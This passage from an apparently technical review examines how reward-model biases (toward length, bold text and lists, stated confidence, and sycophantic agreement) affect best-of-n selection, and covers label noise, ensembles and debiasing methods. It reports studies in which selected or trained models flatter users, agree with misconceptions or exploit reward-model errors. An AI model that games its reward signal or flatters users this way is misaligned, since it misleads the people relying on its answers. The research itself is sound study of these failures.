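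*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) also reports a strong correlation between score and length, across 4,000 answers plotted together. Pooling answers to different questions can produce such a correlation even if length doesn't affect how the reward model ranks answers to the same question, which is the only comparison best-of-n makes. For example, the reward model might give higher scores to answers about history than to answers about arithmetic, and the history answers might also be longer.

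For newer reward models, it matters whether the correlation between score and length is measured within each prompt or across pooled prompts. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five models: three from the Skywork-V2 series, one from the research institute AllenAI, and an older one based on the language model DeBERTa. They used prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 general instructions, and drew 64 answers to each. Within a prompt, the correlation averaged only 0.10. For the same models and benchmark, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, report an average of 0.32 when they pooled the prompts. Both averages ignore the sign, so a preference for short answers counts as much as a preference for long ones.

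Newer reward models therefore seem to depend on length much less than those from 2023, although the two studies used different prompts and base policies. A small average effect of length also doesn't rule out a strong length preference on particular prompts.

### Length with correctness held fixed

Longer answers may score higher because they are better, so Fein and colleagues held correctness fixed, using school maths problems. They paired a correct solution to each problem with an incorrect one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then had a language model expand the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model that scores only correctness should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often before and after the expansion.

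None of the five did. The DeBERTa model usually chose the correct solution when it was verbose, but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and chose the correct solution less often when it was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. One of these models, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, still had a positive correlation of 0.27 between score and length over the varied prompts of the benchmark RewardBench 2, so a developer who looked only at that figure would get the direction of its bias in the maths test wrong.

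One weakness of the test is that asking a language model for a wordier solution can change more than its length, as Reber and colleagues found with other rewrites. It may also be reasonable for the reward model to mark down a 477-word solution to a school maths problem. The lower score is clearly a mistake only when it means the model scores a wrong answer higher.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, used existing comparisons instead of rewrites. FsfairX, a reward model from 2024, chose the better answer 95.1% of the time when it was the longer of the two, but only 77.9% when it was the shorter. A difference in difficulty between the two groups probably explains little of this gap, because two other reward models did about equally well on both. GRM, which has 2 billion parameters, scored 89.9% when the better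 answer was longer and 89.3% when it was shorter, and INF, which has 70 billion, scored 96.7% and 95.7%.

One of their examples shows how such a preference can decide which answer is selected. Two answers explained why leaves change colour in autumn. One was short and correct, while the other was long, used bold text and invented an "autumn hormone". FsfairX scored the short answer −3.05 and the long one −3.03. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference means a preference of barely more than 50% for the long answer, but best-of-n would still return the wrong answer.

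When correctness is held fixed, some reward models give higher scores to longer answers, while others give higher scores to shorter ones. For the second group, any harm from selection would have to come from answers that are too short.

### How much longer the selected answers get

The correlation between score and length within a prompt roughly predicts how fast best-of-n lengthens answers. If scores and lengths are jointly normal, the winner's score is again m(n) standard deviations above average, and its length is above average by m(n) times the correlation, also in standard deviations. At n = 1,000, the winner is 2.3 standard deviations longer than average if the correlation is 0.72, compared with only 0.3 if it is 0.10.

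Singhal and colleagues also measured the longest of eight answers, which is the upper limit on length for best-of-8 with any reward model. In the normal model, selecting by reward is expected to increase length by the gap between the longest and the average answer, multiplied by the correlation between reward and length. The table gives average lengths in tokens (words or pieces of words), all measured except the best-of-8 column, which is estimated from the normal model.

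| Comparisons | Ordinary answer | Best-of-8, estimated | Longest of 8 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 130 | 141 | 230 |
| Stack | 203 | 228 | 249 | 257 |
| RLCD | 59 | 98 | 117 | 94 |

*RRM* (2024) examines the lengths of answers selected by best-of-n at n = 8 and n = 64 on AlpacaEval prompts, using either an ordinary reward model or one trained to ignore features such as length. The ordinary reward model was trained on pairs in which the preferred answer was longer on average. Two values of n give only a coarse picture of the trend, and the distribution of lengths does not measure quality.

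Much of the research on length comes from reinforcement learning, which can't substitute for evidence from best-of-n. The last column of the table shows the results of PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. On WebGPT, PPO produced answers 89 tokens longer than the longest of eight samples. Extending the normal estimate to best-of-1,000 gives about 167 tokens, still far below PPO's 230. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that answers under PPO approached the model's maximum generation length. Best-of-n can produce answers that long only if the base policy already does.

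### Two ways for length to mislead

The two length examples from Gao and colleagues, described earlier, illustrate different kinds of Goodhart failure. In the extremal example, extra length stops helping outside the range the reward model was trained on. In the causal example, length and quality are correlated only because they share a cause.

Either flaw would produce the same correlation between reward and length. To tell them apart, an experimenter could compare quality across lengths, then pad some answers with words that add no information. In the extremal example, quality rises with length up to a point and then levels off or drops. In the causal example, quality may rise with length across all ordinary answers, but the padded answers are no better than the originals.

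Neither example is enough to make gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues describe extra length that no longer improves quality, which would slow or stop the gains from selection. Gold reward would fall only if very long answers were worse than shorter ones. Gao and colleagues do mention seeing optimised models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones, but in other experiments.

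The extremal explanation also requires selection to favour answers of lengths that were uncommon in the reward model's training data. The WebGPT training answers averaged 169 tokens, so even the longest of eight samples, at 141 tokens, was shorter than a typical training answer. The RLCD training answers averaged only 45 tokens, while the longest of eight samples averaged 117. A reward model's preference for length could therefore keep selected answers within the usual training lengths on one task and push them well beyond those lengths on another, even at the same n.

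### Whether longer selected answers are worse

None of these studies tracks length and quality together as n grows and shows that the added length lowers quality. The evidence on length goes no further than the second step, the growth in length, and much of the evidence for that step is indirect.

The closest thing to a test of harm is again selecting the longest of eight answers. This is the most extreme length bias possible, so it should noticeably lower quality if longer answers from the base policy are much worse. Singhal and colleagues compared the longest answer with an ordinary one on 500 prompts from each dataset, using simulated annotators built on OpenAI's language models. The annotators preferred the longest answer in 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 52% on RLCD. Only the Stack result differed significantly from 50%.

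On WebGPT and RLCD, then, length was much like the harmless feature in the earlier examples. A preference for it would waste some of the selection without making answers noticeably worse. On Stack, length was a useful sign of quality. But the experiment covers only n = 8, and very long answers may appear only at much larger n. Singhal and colleagues also warn that the simulated annotators may favour length themselves.

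Reinforcement learning gave different results from selection, even when length was the only goal. Singhal and colleagues used PPO to train a model to write answers close to a target length. On WebGPT, its answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons with the original model's. Choosing the longest of eight samples gave answers that averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Training for length evidently changed something else about the answers too, so a gain or loss after such training can't be attributed to length alone.

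When Fein and colleagues weakened the length preferences of their five reward models and repeated the selection, average best-of-64 accuracy on school maths rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Favouring length therefore seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly on that task. Because the comparison covers only n = 64, it doesn't show whether accuracy was falling as n increased.

The programming task in the audit by Gui and colleagues comes closer to a real downturn, since the highest-ranked wrong programs were longer than other wrong programs. But nobody has shown that they ranked highly because of their length.

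### Why judges can't easily settle the question

Maths and programming answers can be checked for correctness, but someone has to judge the quality of explanations and advice, so a preference for length may do most of its harm there. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160 in conversations from the LMSYS chatbot arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. Among AlpacaEval answers judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239.

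These differences don't show whether the judges were mistaken. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often prefer a thorough explanation with supporting evidence to a brief, vague one, and sometimes ask for a long answer. It leaves open whether human preference should be independent of length. A reward model that scores longer answers higher may be copying sound judgements, careless ones or both.

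A gold reward model trained on such judgements may favour length as the proxy does, and so fail to detect the loss of quality. Human judges could do the same.

### Length-controlled evaluation

One remedy is to compare only answers of similar length. *reWordBench* (2025) did this when it compared the best-of-n choices of an ordinary reward model with those of one trained to score more consistently. It kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. The second model's choices won 58% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 57% on another. Matching left 100 to 250 pairs per setting, so the margin of error was at least six percentage points. Matching also discards the cases where one reward model picked a much longer answer, which are needed to find out whether length does harm.

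Length-controlled AlpacaEval keeps all the comparisons and adjusts for length statistically. A regression predicts the judge's choices from several factors, including the difference in length between the two answers. The length-controlled win rate is what the regression would predict if that difference were zero.

Suppose a model's answers win 60% of comparisons and are always longer than the reference answers by the same amount. A 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.41, the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4. If the regression estimates that the extra length adds 0.6 to the log-odds, subtracting it leaves −0.19, which corresponds to a length-controlled win rate of 45%.

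Adjusting win rates for length can reverse a conclusion. Shinoda and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on preferences labelled by GRM, then repeated the training after subtracting a length penalty from GRM's scores. The penalty cut the average answer from 2,193 to 1,571 characters. The ordinary win rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%, while the length-controlled rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5%. The experiment used training rather than best-of-n, but the two rates could also move in opposite directions for answers selected by best-of-n.

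Neither number is automatically the right one. The regression can remove credit that a judge gives to padding, but it may also remove deserved credit because it can't distinguish padding from useful detail. If a judge correctly marks down an overlong answer, setting the length difference to zero removes that penalty too, which can hide the harm we are looking for. And if the regression models extra length as always moving the judge in the same direction, it can't represent length that helps at first and then hurts.

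Plotting both win rates against n would still be informative. If the ordinary rate fell and the length-controlled rate didn't, length would be a plausible cause of the decline. If both fell, something else was probably getting worse too. The win rates wouldn't show what it was because length-controlled AlpacaEval doesn't report how other features of the answers change, as Lamparth and colleagues point out. An answer can become more confident or more heavily formatted without becoming longer.

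## Evidence on formatting, confident tone and flattery

Bold text, bulleted lists, a confident tone and agreement with the user could lower quality in the same way as length. Three links are needed to show that a feature is responsible. The first is that the reward model gives higher scores for the feature itself, and researchers have found this for formatting, confidence and flattery in at least some reward models. They have tested the other two links much less.

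| Feature | Do reward models favour it? | Does it become more common as n grows? | Does the increase lower quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Usually yes for bold text and lists; varies for emojis and exclamation marks | Yes, moderately, in one experiment | Not measured |
| Confident tone | Yes for stated confidence scores; less direct evidence for tone | Not measured | Not measured |
| Flattery | Sometimes, depending on the model and the question | Mixed; two of three measures fell | Clearly harmful when the user is wrong, but no downturn found |

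One reason for the imbalance is that benchmarks for reward models usually compare two answers at a time, which can only test the first link. These benchmarks now cover many biases. *BiasReducer* (2026), for example, uses a benchmark with separate tests for assertiveness, sycophancy and five other superficial features.

### The same answer with and without formatting

To isolate the effect of formatting, Zhang and colleagues started with answers that seven language models had written to chatbot users' questions. They chose 200 that contained a particular pattern, such as bold text, and removed the pattern from each. They then recorded how often a reward model scored the original above the stripped version. A reward model with no preference should score the original higher about 50% of the time, give or take seven percentage points with 200 pairs.

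| Reward model | Bold text | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% |
| Pairwise Llama 3 8B | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% |

All four models strongly favoured bold text but differed on the other patterns. FsfairX scored the version with emojis lower in 85% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge, favoured every pattern tested, including bold text (89.5%) and emojis (86.8%).

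The result for exclamation marks shows why the two answers need to be otherwise identical. In the paired test, FsfairX usually gave the answer with more exclamation marks a lower score. On ordinary comparisons, however, Shinoda and colleagues found that it chose the better answer 90.8% of the time when that answer had more exclamation marks and only 71.1% when it had fewer, which looks like a preference for them. The comparisons where the better answer had fewer were probably harder for other reasons, since two other reward models also did worse on them.

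A high win rate in the paired test can come from a preference too weak to affect selection much. RM-Bench, a benchmark that sets style against correctness, gives a better idea of the preference's size. Each question has a right and a wrong answer, both written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as bold text and lists. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on a public set of comparisons and tested it on these pairs. It chose the right answer 70.6% of the time when both answers had the same style, 87.6% when the right answer had the richer style, and 42.4% when the wrong answer did. If the gaps between the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed, these figures imply that a richer style added slightly more to the score than being right did.

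Shinoda and colleagues found similar results for three other reward models. When the wrong answer had the richer style, accuracy was 45.7% for GRM, 49.8% for FsfairX, and 52.4% for INF. In two of the three style pairings, the richer answer was also longer, so formatting accounts for only part of the effect.

Some style biases matter less for best-of-n than for other uses of a reward model. Fein and colleagues warn that a reward model may give higher scores to phrasing typical of certain families of language models. That could distort a comparison between two language models, but in best-of-n all the candidates come from the same base policy.

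### Creating a formatting bias on purpose

Zhang and colleagues also showed that a small amount of training data can produce such a preference. They started with UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons based on GPT-4's ratings, and removed every pair with a response that contained bold text or a list. They then added a few pairs in which the same answer appeared with and without the formatting, always marking the formatted version as better. The table gives the resulting reward models' preferences in the paired test. Each figure outside the first row comes from a separate model.

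| Added pairs, as a share of the training data | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

The largest share in the table is at most about 500 pairs. These pairs probably had such a large effect because the two answers in each pair differed only in formatting and no other pairs in the data contradicted them. In ordinary preference data, differences in formatting come mixed with differences in content, so 500 badly labelled pairs might have a smaller effect.

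Zhang and colleagues then used four of their reward models for best-of-n sampling from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, on 805 AlpacaEval prompts and about 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts. One of the reward models had learned from added pairs of both kinds, and favoured bold text in 83% of paired tests and lists in 80%. As n grew, the share of its selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

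Both patterns also became more common with the other three reward models, including the one with no added pairs, which had shown no preference for lists in the paired test. Lists may simply appear more often in better or longer answers. Only the additional increase with the deliberately biased models is evidence that a preference for formatting makes formatting more common. Zhang and colleagues report that they typically found such an increase.

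The increase is modest for such lopsided preferences. If 42.8% of the responses to every prompt contained bold text, and the reward model always scored these above the rest, 67% of selected responses would contain bold text at n = 2 and 99% at n = 8. Bold text may have affected the reward less than other differences between responses did. Or the base policy may use bold text nearly always on some prompts and almost never on others, so that responses to the same prompt rarely differ in whether they contain it.

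### Whether more formatting means worse answers

Zhang and colleagues did not measure the quality of the selected responses, so their experiment establishes the second link for formatting but not the third.

A reward model's preference for a feature unrelated to quality may do little harm, since it only slows the gains from selection. If bold text is such a feature, and the reward model always picks an answer with bold text over one without, best-of-100 returns the best of the roughly 43 answers that have it. The user then does about as well as with best-of-43 and no such preference.

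A reward model can also strongly prefer bold text and still produce large gains from selection. ArmoRM favoured bold text in 98% of pairs, yet it was the model with which Huang and colleagues found a large improvement in school maths at n = 8,192. Maths solutions may not vary much in formatting, though, so this is only weak evidence about explanations and advice.

People don't necessarily regard formatted answers as worse, either. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, and used the double rewrites from *RATE* to correct for unintended changes. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Four reward models trained on the same public data scored the answer with lists higher about as often as people preferred it, and differed from the majority human judgment in only about 15% of pairs.

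The same reward models disagreed with human judgements in more than half of the pairs that tested needless jargon or vagueness. The vague answers listed many general claims instead of explaining a few specific ones. If human judgement supplies the gold reward, a preference for jargon or vagueness is therefore more likely to cause a downturn than a preference for lists. But these studies didn't track either feature as n grew.

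Formatting can also sway a judge that supplies the gold reward. Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which GPT-4 preferred answer B to answer A, but switched to A when they improved A's formatting. In one example, which asked for the length of a building's shadow, both answers were correct and B was more rigorous, but GPT-4 preferred A once it had bold text.

### Why annotators reward confidence

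A preference for confident answers may come from the annotators. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers for quality, a second looked for errors, and a third rated assertiveness. Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that assertive answers may really be better, or good answers may seem more assertive.

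The error counts are more informative. The researchers themselves checked a sample of the answers and compared their results with the crowdworkers'. The table leaves out cases where the model refused to answer.

| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers | According to crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| None | 20.3% | 4.3% |
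| Write authoritatively | 24.6% | 2.2% |

Crowdworkers noticed the fewest errors in the answers that contained the most errors, although they were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked at most about 60 answers for each instruction, so the differences between their own three figures could be due to chance, but the gap between 24.6% and 2.2% is too large for that. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for factual errors.

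Errors like these affect the labels that reward models learn from, and would also distort a gold reward based on crowdworkers' ratings.

### Reward models and stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour confidence when the answer stays the same. They made two copies of each answer and added a confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 for one copy and from 0 to 3 for the other, with a prompt explaining the scale. The two models they examined, ArmoRM and a language model that can also serve as a reward model, consistently gave the more confident copy a higher reward.

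Favouring high confidence isn't necessarily a mistake when the answer is good, since confidence is then appropriate. But the models also favoured high confidence for the worse answer in the original pair. When Leng and colleagues gave the worse answer a high confidence score and the better one a low score, the models chose the worse answer much more often than without the scores.

The evidence therefore supports the first link well for stated confidence. It is less direct for a confident tone, because answers do not normally include a line such as "Confidence: 9". Leng and colleagues note that reward models' training data generally contain no such scores.

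Neither Hosking and colleagues nor Leng and colleagues tested best-of-n. The effect of favouring confidence there would depend on whether the more confident answers to a question are more or less likely to be right, and the findings conflict. Hosking and colleagues found more errors in authoritative answers. Leng and colleagues measured how often a correct answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one, counting ties as half. For a Llama 3 model before reinforcement learning, the figure was between 51% and 65% on six sets of questions. Confidence was therefore a weak sign of correctness, and favouring it might help a little.

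Best-of-n chooses among answers to the same question, written under the same instructions. Hosking and colleagues compared answers written under different instructions, and Leng and colleagues pooled answers to different questions, so neither comparison quite matches best-of-n.

Best-of-n sampling can raise stated confidence only if the base policy's answers vary in confidence. Leng and colleagues found that language models gave a wider range of confidence scores before preference training than after it, when nearly all their scores were high. Best-of-n would therefore have more room to raise stated confidence when sampling from a model that has not had preference training.

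### Flattery under best-of-n sampling

Sycophancy means flattery or undue agreement with the user. To look for its origin, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 human comparisons of chatbot responses in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Other things being equal, annotators were somewhat more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs. They also favoured truthful responses. A reward model trained on such data would therefore learn both preferences, which conflict when the user is wrong.

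Sharma and colleagues then ran best-of-n with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They drew 32 responses to each prompt from a version of an earlier model, Claude 1.3, and selected the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. They measured three kinds of sycophancy:

- Feedback sycophancy is giving an argument more praise when the user claims to like it than when the user claims to dislike it.
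- Answer sycophancy is changing the answer to a factual question to fit the user's suggestion.
- Mimicry sycophancy is repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

For comparison, the selection was repeated with a short exchange added to the start of each conversation shown to the reward model. In this exchange, the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The addition made the reward model less favourable to sycophancy.

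The ordinary reward model consistently selected more sycophantic responses than the modified one, but answer and mimicry sycophancy still fell as n grew. On balance, the ordinary model's scores therefore worked against these two kinds of sycophancy, though less strongly than they could have. If gold reward measured only truthfulness, this would leave it lower than it could have been but would not make it fall as n grew.

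Reinforcement learning had a different effect. Mimicry and feedback sycophancy both rose while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with the same reward model. The training started from a different model and used different prompts, so the method may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, as with length, results from reinforcement learning can't substitute for results from best-of-n.

### When the truth is hard to recognise

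The Claude 2 reward model did worse when Sharma and colleagues tested it on harder cases. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a language model write responses that agreed with them. To make these responses persuasive, they used the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another reward model. The Claude 2 reward model usually scored a truthful explanation higher than the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time.

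When the truthful response was a correction without reasons, the reward model scored the agreeing response higher in 95% of cases. This figure may reflect a preference for detail as much as for agreement.

Sharma and colleagues also used the Claude 2 reward model to select from 4,096 responses by a model instructed to be sycophantic, some of which corrected the user anyway. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected responses were sycophantic. A perfect selector would have reduced this to about 25%, the share of these misconceptions for which no response was truthful. So when a truthful response was available, the reward model selected one only about a third of the time. Averaged over all the misconceptions, selection still made responses more truthful.

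An average can hide questions on which selection does harm. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compares the reward model's scores for an answer that agrees with the user's mistake and one that corrects it, and calls the difference reward tilt. Drawing more responses should make agreement more common if the agreeing answer scores higher, and rarer if the correction does.

Suppose half of the responses to every question agree with the user's mistake. On 80% of the questions the reward model always scores a correction higher, and on the other 20% it always scores agreement higher. As n grows, the overall rate of agreement falls from 50% to 20%. But on the questions where agreement scores higher, the rate rises from 50% to 100%, so sampling more responses makes the results worse.

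### Newer evidence on flattery

Lamparth and colleagues list overconfidence and sycophantic agreement among the biases of state-of-the-art reward models. Instructions to avoid sycophancy don't reliably keep it out of the training labels. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that scores each response on a list of behaviours and learns how much weight to give each one. The language model Gemma produced the labels, following a constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. That constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model still learned a positive weight for it.

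Other results suggest that reward models prefer flattery no more strongly than people do. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added praise for the user's question and exaggerated agreement, people and the four reward models each preferred the flattering version about half the time. But the reward models disagreed with the majority of people in about 41% of pairs, not far below the 50% we would expect if their choices were unrelated.

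Language models acting as judges, by contrast, preferred the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, so they would be a poor source of gold reward for measuring the harm from flattery.

Much of the sycophancy in a selected answer may also come from the base policy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of open language models (SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3). Training on preferences added little or nothing. Excessive validation of the user and reluctance to give direct advice jumped earlier, when the models learned to imitate example responses. Uncritical acceptance of the user's framing was common even before that. A high rate of flattery at n = 100 therefore doesn't show that selection caused it, unless the rate at n = 1 was clearly lower.

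## What happens when the noise or the bias is removed

The most direct way to find the cause of a downturn is to remove one source of error, repeat the selection and compare the two curves. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the removed error caused the downturn. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 70% and then falls to 65% as n grows. A change that adds five points at every n makes the reward model more useful, but accuracy still falls by five points after its peak.

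### Clean and noisy labels

Gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments even though their training labels contained no noise, so a downturn doesn't require noisy labels, though noise may make one worse. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the design with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, once with clean labels and once with 25% of the labels flipped. They chose 25% because human annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. They selected from up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

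With clean labels, Coste and colleagues found the fall in gold reward hard to see in this range, so they used noisy labels to show it. But they also trained five copies of a 44-million-parameter proxy on identical data with clean labels, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. Gold reward fell with some of the copies, but not with the one that did worst on held-out comparisons. Chance differences between training runs can therefore decide whether gold reward falls, and this standard check may not reveal which runs will go wrong.

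Noisy labels differ from random noise in the scores because they affect the scores only through training, which can turn random labelling errors into a systematic bias. Suppose that in several pairs with flipped labels, the answer marked as better happens to open with a question. The reward model may learn to favour answers that open with a question.

Wrong labels also make the data less informative. Flipping a quarter of them halves the average effect of any pattern in the data (75% minus 25% leaves 50%), and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many comparisons. The 46,000 noisy comparisons that Coste and colleagues used are therefore about as informative as 11,500 clean ones. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward declined more with less data, so label noise might worsen the decline just by reducing the effective amount of data.

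Aouad and colleagues compared training on clean and noisy labels, keeping the starting weights, the order of the comparisons and the test responses the same. In the noisy version, 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the clean ones. Their noise mostly affects pairs of similar quality, whereas simple flipping can also mark a terrible answer as better than an excellent one. With noisy labels, the peak gold reward still grew with the amount of data in much the same way, but less regularly, and the R² of the fit for the smallest proxy dropped from 0.992 to 0.951. These fits describe only the peaks, so they don't show whether noisy labels made gold reward fall further afterwards.

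### Averaging separately trained reward models

Suppose the error of each reward model has two independent parts, one that every training run shares and one peculiar to the run. Averaging the scores of k models leaves the shared part alone and shrinks the other:

variance of the average's error = Var(shared) + Var(run-specific)/k

If the fall in gold reward disappears as the number of reward models, k, grows, it depended on errors specific to individual training runs. If it persists with many models, the errors they share are probably enough to cause it.

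It is tempting to equate run-specific error with noise and shared error with bias, but both kinds of error can be either.

| | Follows a feature | Follows no identifiable feature |
|---|---|---|
| Differs between runs | One run favours long answers, another short ones | Each run misjudges different answers |
| Same in every run | All runs favour long answers because the labels do | All runs misjudge the same answers, for no visible reason |

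Averaging reward models removes the errors in the upper row, including those that depend on a feature. In the earlier example, quality suffers when an answer has too much or too little of a feature. Suppose one reward model scores answers by q + f and another by q − f, where f is the amount of the feature and q is the quality of everything else. Each is biased and produces a downturn, with a gold reward of only 0.37 at n = 1,000. Their average is q, which gives a gold reward of 3.24 and no downturn. The disappearance of a downturn under averaging therefore doesn't prove that random noise caused it.

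Averaging reward models can also fail to prevent a fall in gold reward caused by random noise. If the errors are heavy-tailed, one model's huge error can still lift the average. With Student-t errors and ν = 3, averaging five models makes errors above a given large size about 25 times rarer, but the tail decays at the same rate as before, so gold reward would still fall, though at a larger n.

Coste and colleagues therefore also tried two rules that were more cautious. One takes the lowest of the five scores, and the other takes their average and subtracts a penalty proportional to their variance.

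| Answer | Scores from five models | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, correct | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| C, wrong | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 3.0 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.19 |

One model's mistake is enough to make C win on the average, but B wins under both cautious rules.

With clean labels, Coste and colleagues saw no downturn under any of the three rules. With noisy labels, gold reward still fell when they used the average, but not when they used either cautious rule. All five models had learned from the same wrong labels, so they may have shared some errors, which averaging could not cancel. But taking the lowest score can't correct an error that all five models make to the same degree either, and it still prevented the fall. This suggests that the models disagreed about many of the bad answers that the average selected, so errors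 specific to individual training runs probably contributed to the fall.

At n = 12,500, the ensembles also raised gold reward by about 30% over a single model with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. This improvement is weak evidence about the downturn, because the average, which still produced a fall, did almost as well as the two rules that didn't. With noisy labels, its choices beat those of single models on 57.8% of prompts, compared with 58.3% for the lowest score and 58.2% for the variance penalty.

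### Errors that every model shares

*Helping or Herding?* found more shared error than Coste and colleagues did. Its reward models learned from human comparisons, and some differed in the random seed used for pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from ordinary text. The models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles all started from the same pretrained model.

The response that one reward model scored highest received higher scores from models with the same pretraining run than from models with different ones. Models from the same pretraining run therefore share some errors, and averaging their scores doesn't remove them. Ensembles that combined different pretraining runs did better than ensembles that varied only the later training, and both did better than single models.

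Even the more varied ensembles did not prevent every failure. In one example, every model in an ensemble gave a high score to a long reply that did not answer the user. After reinforcement learning, summarisers tuned for factual accuracy wrote too little, those tuned for overall quality wrote too much, and assistants overused formulaic answers. The study's best-of-n tests used at most 64 responses, so they can't show whether such errors cause a fall at n = 10,000.

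The two studies also count errors differently. In Coste and colleagues' design, as in others with a gold model, a preference that the reward models learn from the labels doesn't count as an error. With human labels, every model in the ensemble can learn a preference for long answers that a person reading the output would still count as a mistake. So it is unsurprising that ensembles look more successful with a gold model.

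Taking the lowest score can also let one model's scores determine every choice. Training depends only on the differences between scores, so one model might score every response to a prompt two points lower than the others do, and its score could then always be the lowest. *Helping or Herding?* avoids this with a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

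*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains these results mathematically for bounded rewards. As an ensemble grows, its policy approaches the one that the models' average reward favours. This is the right policy if the average reward is unbiased, but otherwise adding models makes the ensemble converge on their shared mistake. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) sums up the experimental work similarly, saying that ensembles can slow the exploitation of reward-model errors but don't prevent it.

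### Removing a preference for a feature

If a preference for length or bold text causes a downturn, the downturn should shrink when that preference goes. Shinoda and colleagues tested three ways of removing such preferences without retraining the reward model:

- A length penalty subtracts 0.001 points for each character.
- A regression estimates how much of each score is due to length, using answers of similar length, and subtracts it.
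- A neuron intervention finds the units inside the reward model whose activity most closely tracks length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words shared with the prompt. It then fixes each of them at its median value. This changes fewer than 2% of all units.

They used RM-Bench, which pairs right and wrong answers in different styles. A reward model with no preference for style should pick the right answer about equally often, whichever answer has the richer style.

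| Reward model and change | Accuracy when the right answer is richer in style | When the wrong answer is |
|---|---|---|
| GRM, unchanged | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% |
| GRM, regression | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| GRM, neuron intervention | 86.2% | 47.6% |
| FsfairX, unchanged | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX, regression | 59.6% | 80.1% |
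| FsfairX, neuron intervention | 89.0% | 49.0% |

The neuron intervention hardly changed either model's preference for style. The regression removed nearly all of GRM's preference but reversed FsfairX's, which shows that a correction for length can go too far. GRM's overall accuracy rose only from 68.0% to 68.9%, because losses on one kind of pair nearly cancelled gains on the other.

Shinoda and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best and worst of five answers, then trained language models on these pairs. They did not run best-of-n sampling over a range of n. With the neuron intervention, the trained Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 47.5% to 50.1% for GRM and from 49.7% to 51.2% for FsfairX. But with FsfairX, the intervention made the answers picked as best slightly more likely to be longer and to contain more bold text than those picked as worst, so the higher win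 rate did not come from a weaker preference for those two features.

Other methods change how the reward model is built or trained. *ODIN* (2024) splits the reward into two parts, one for length and one for content quality, and trains them to stay separate. Its models scored better at a given length under two reinforcement-learning algorithms, but that result does not cover best-of-n.

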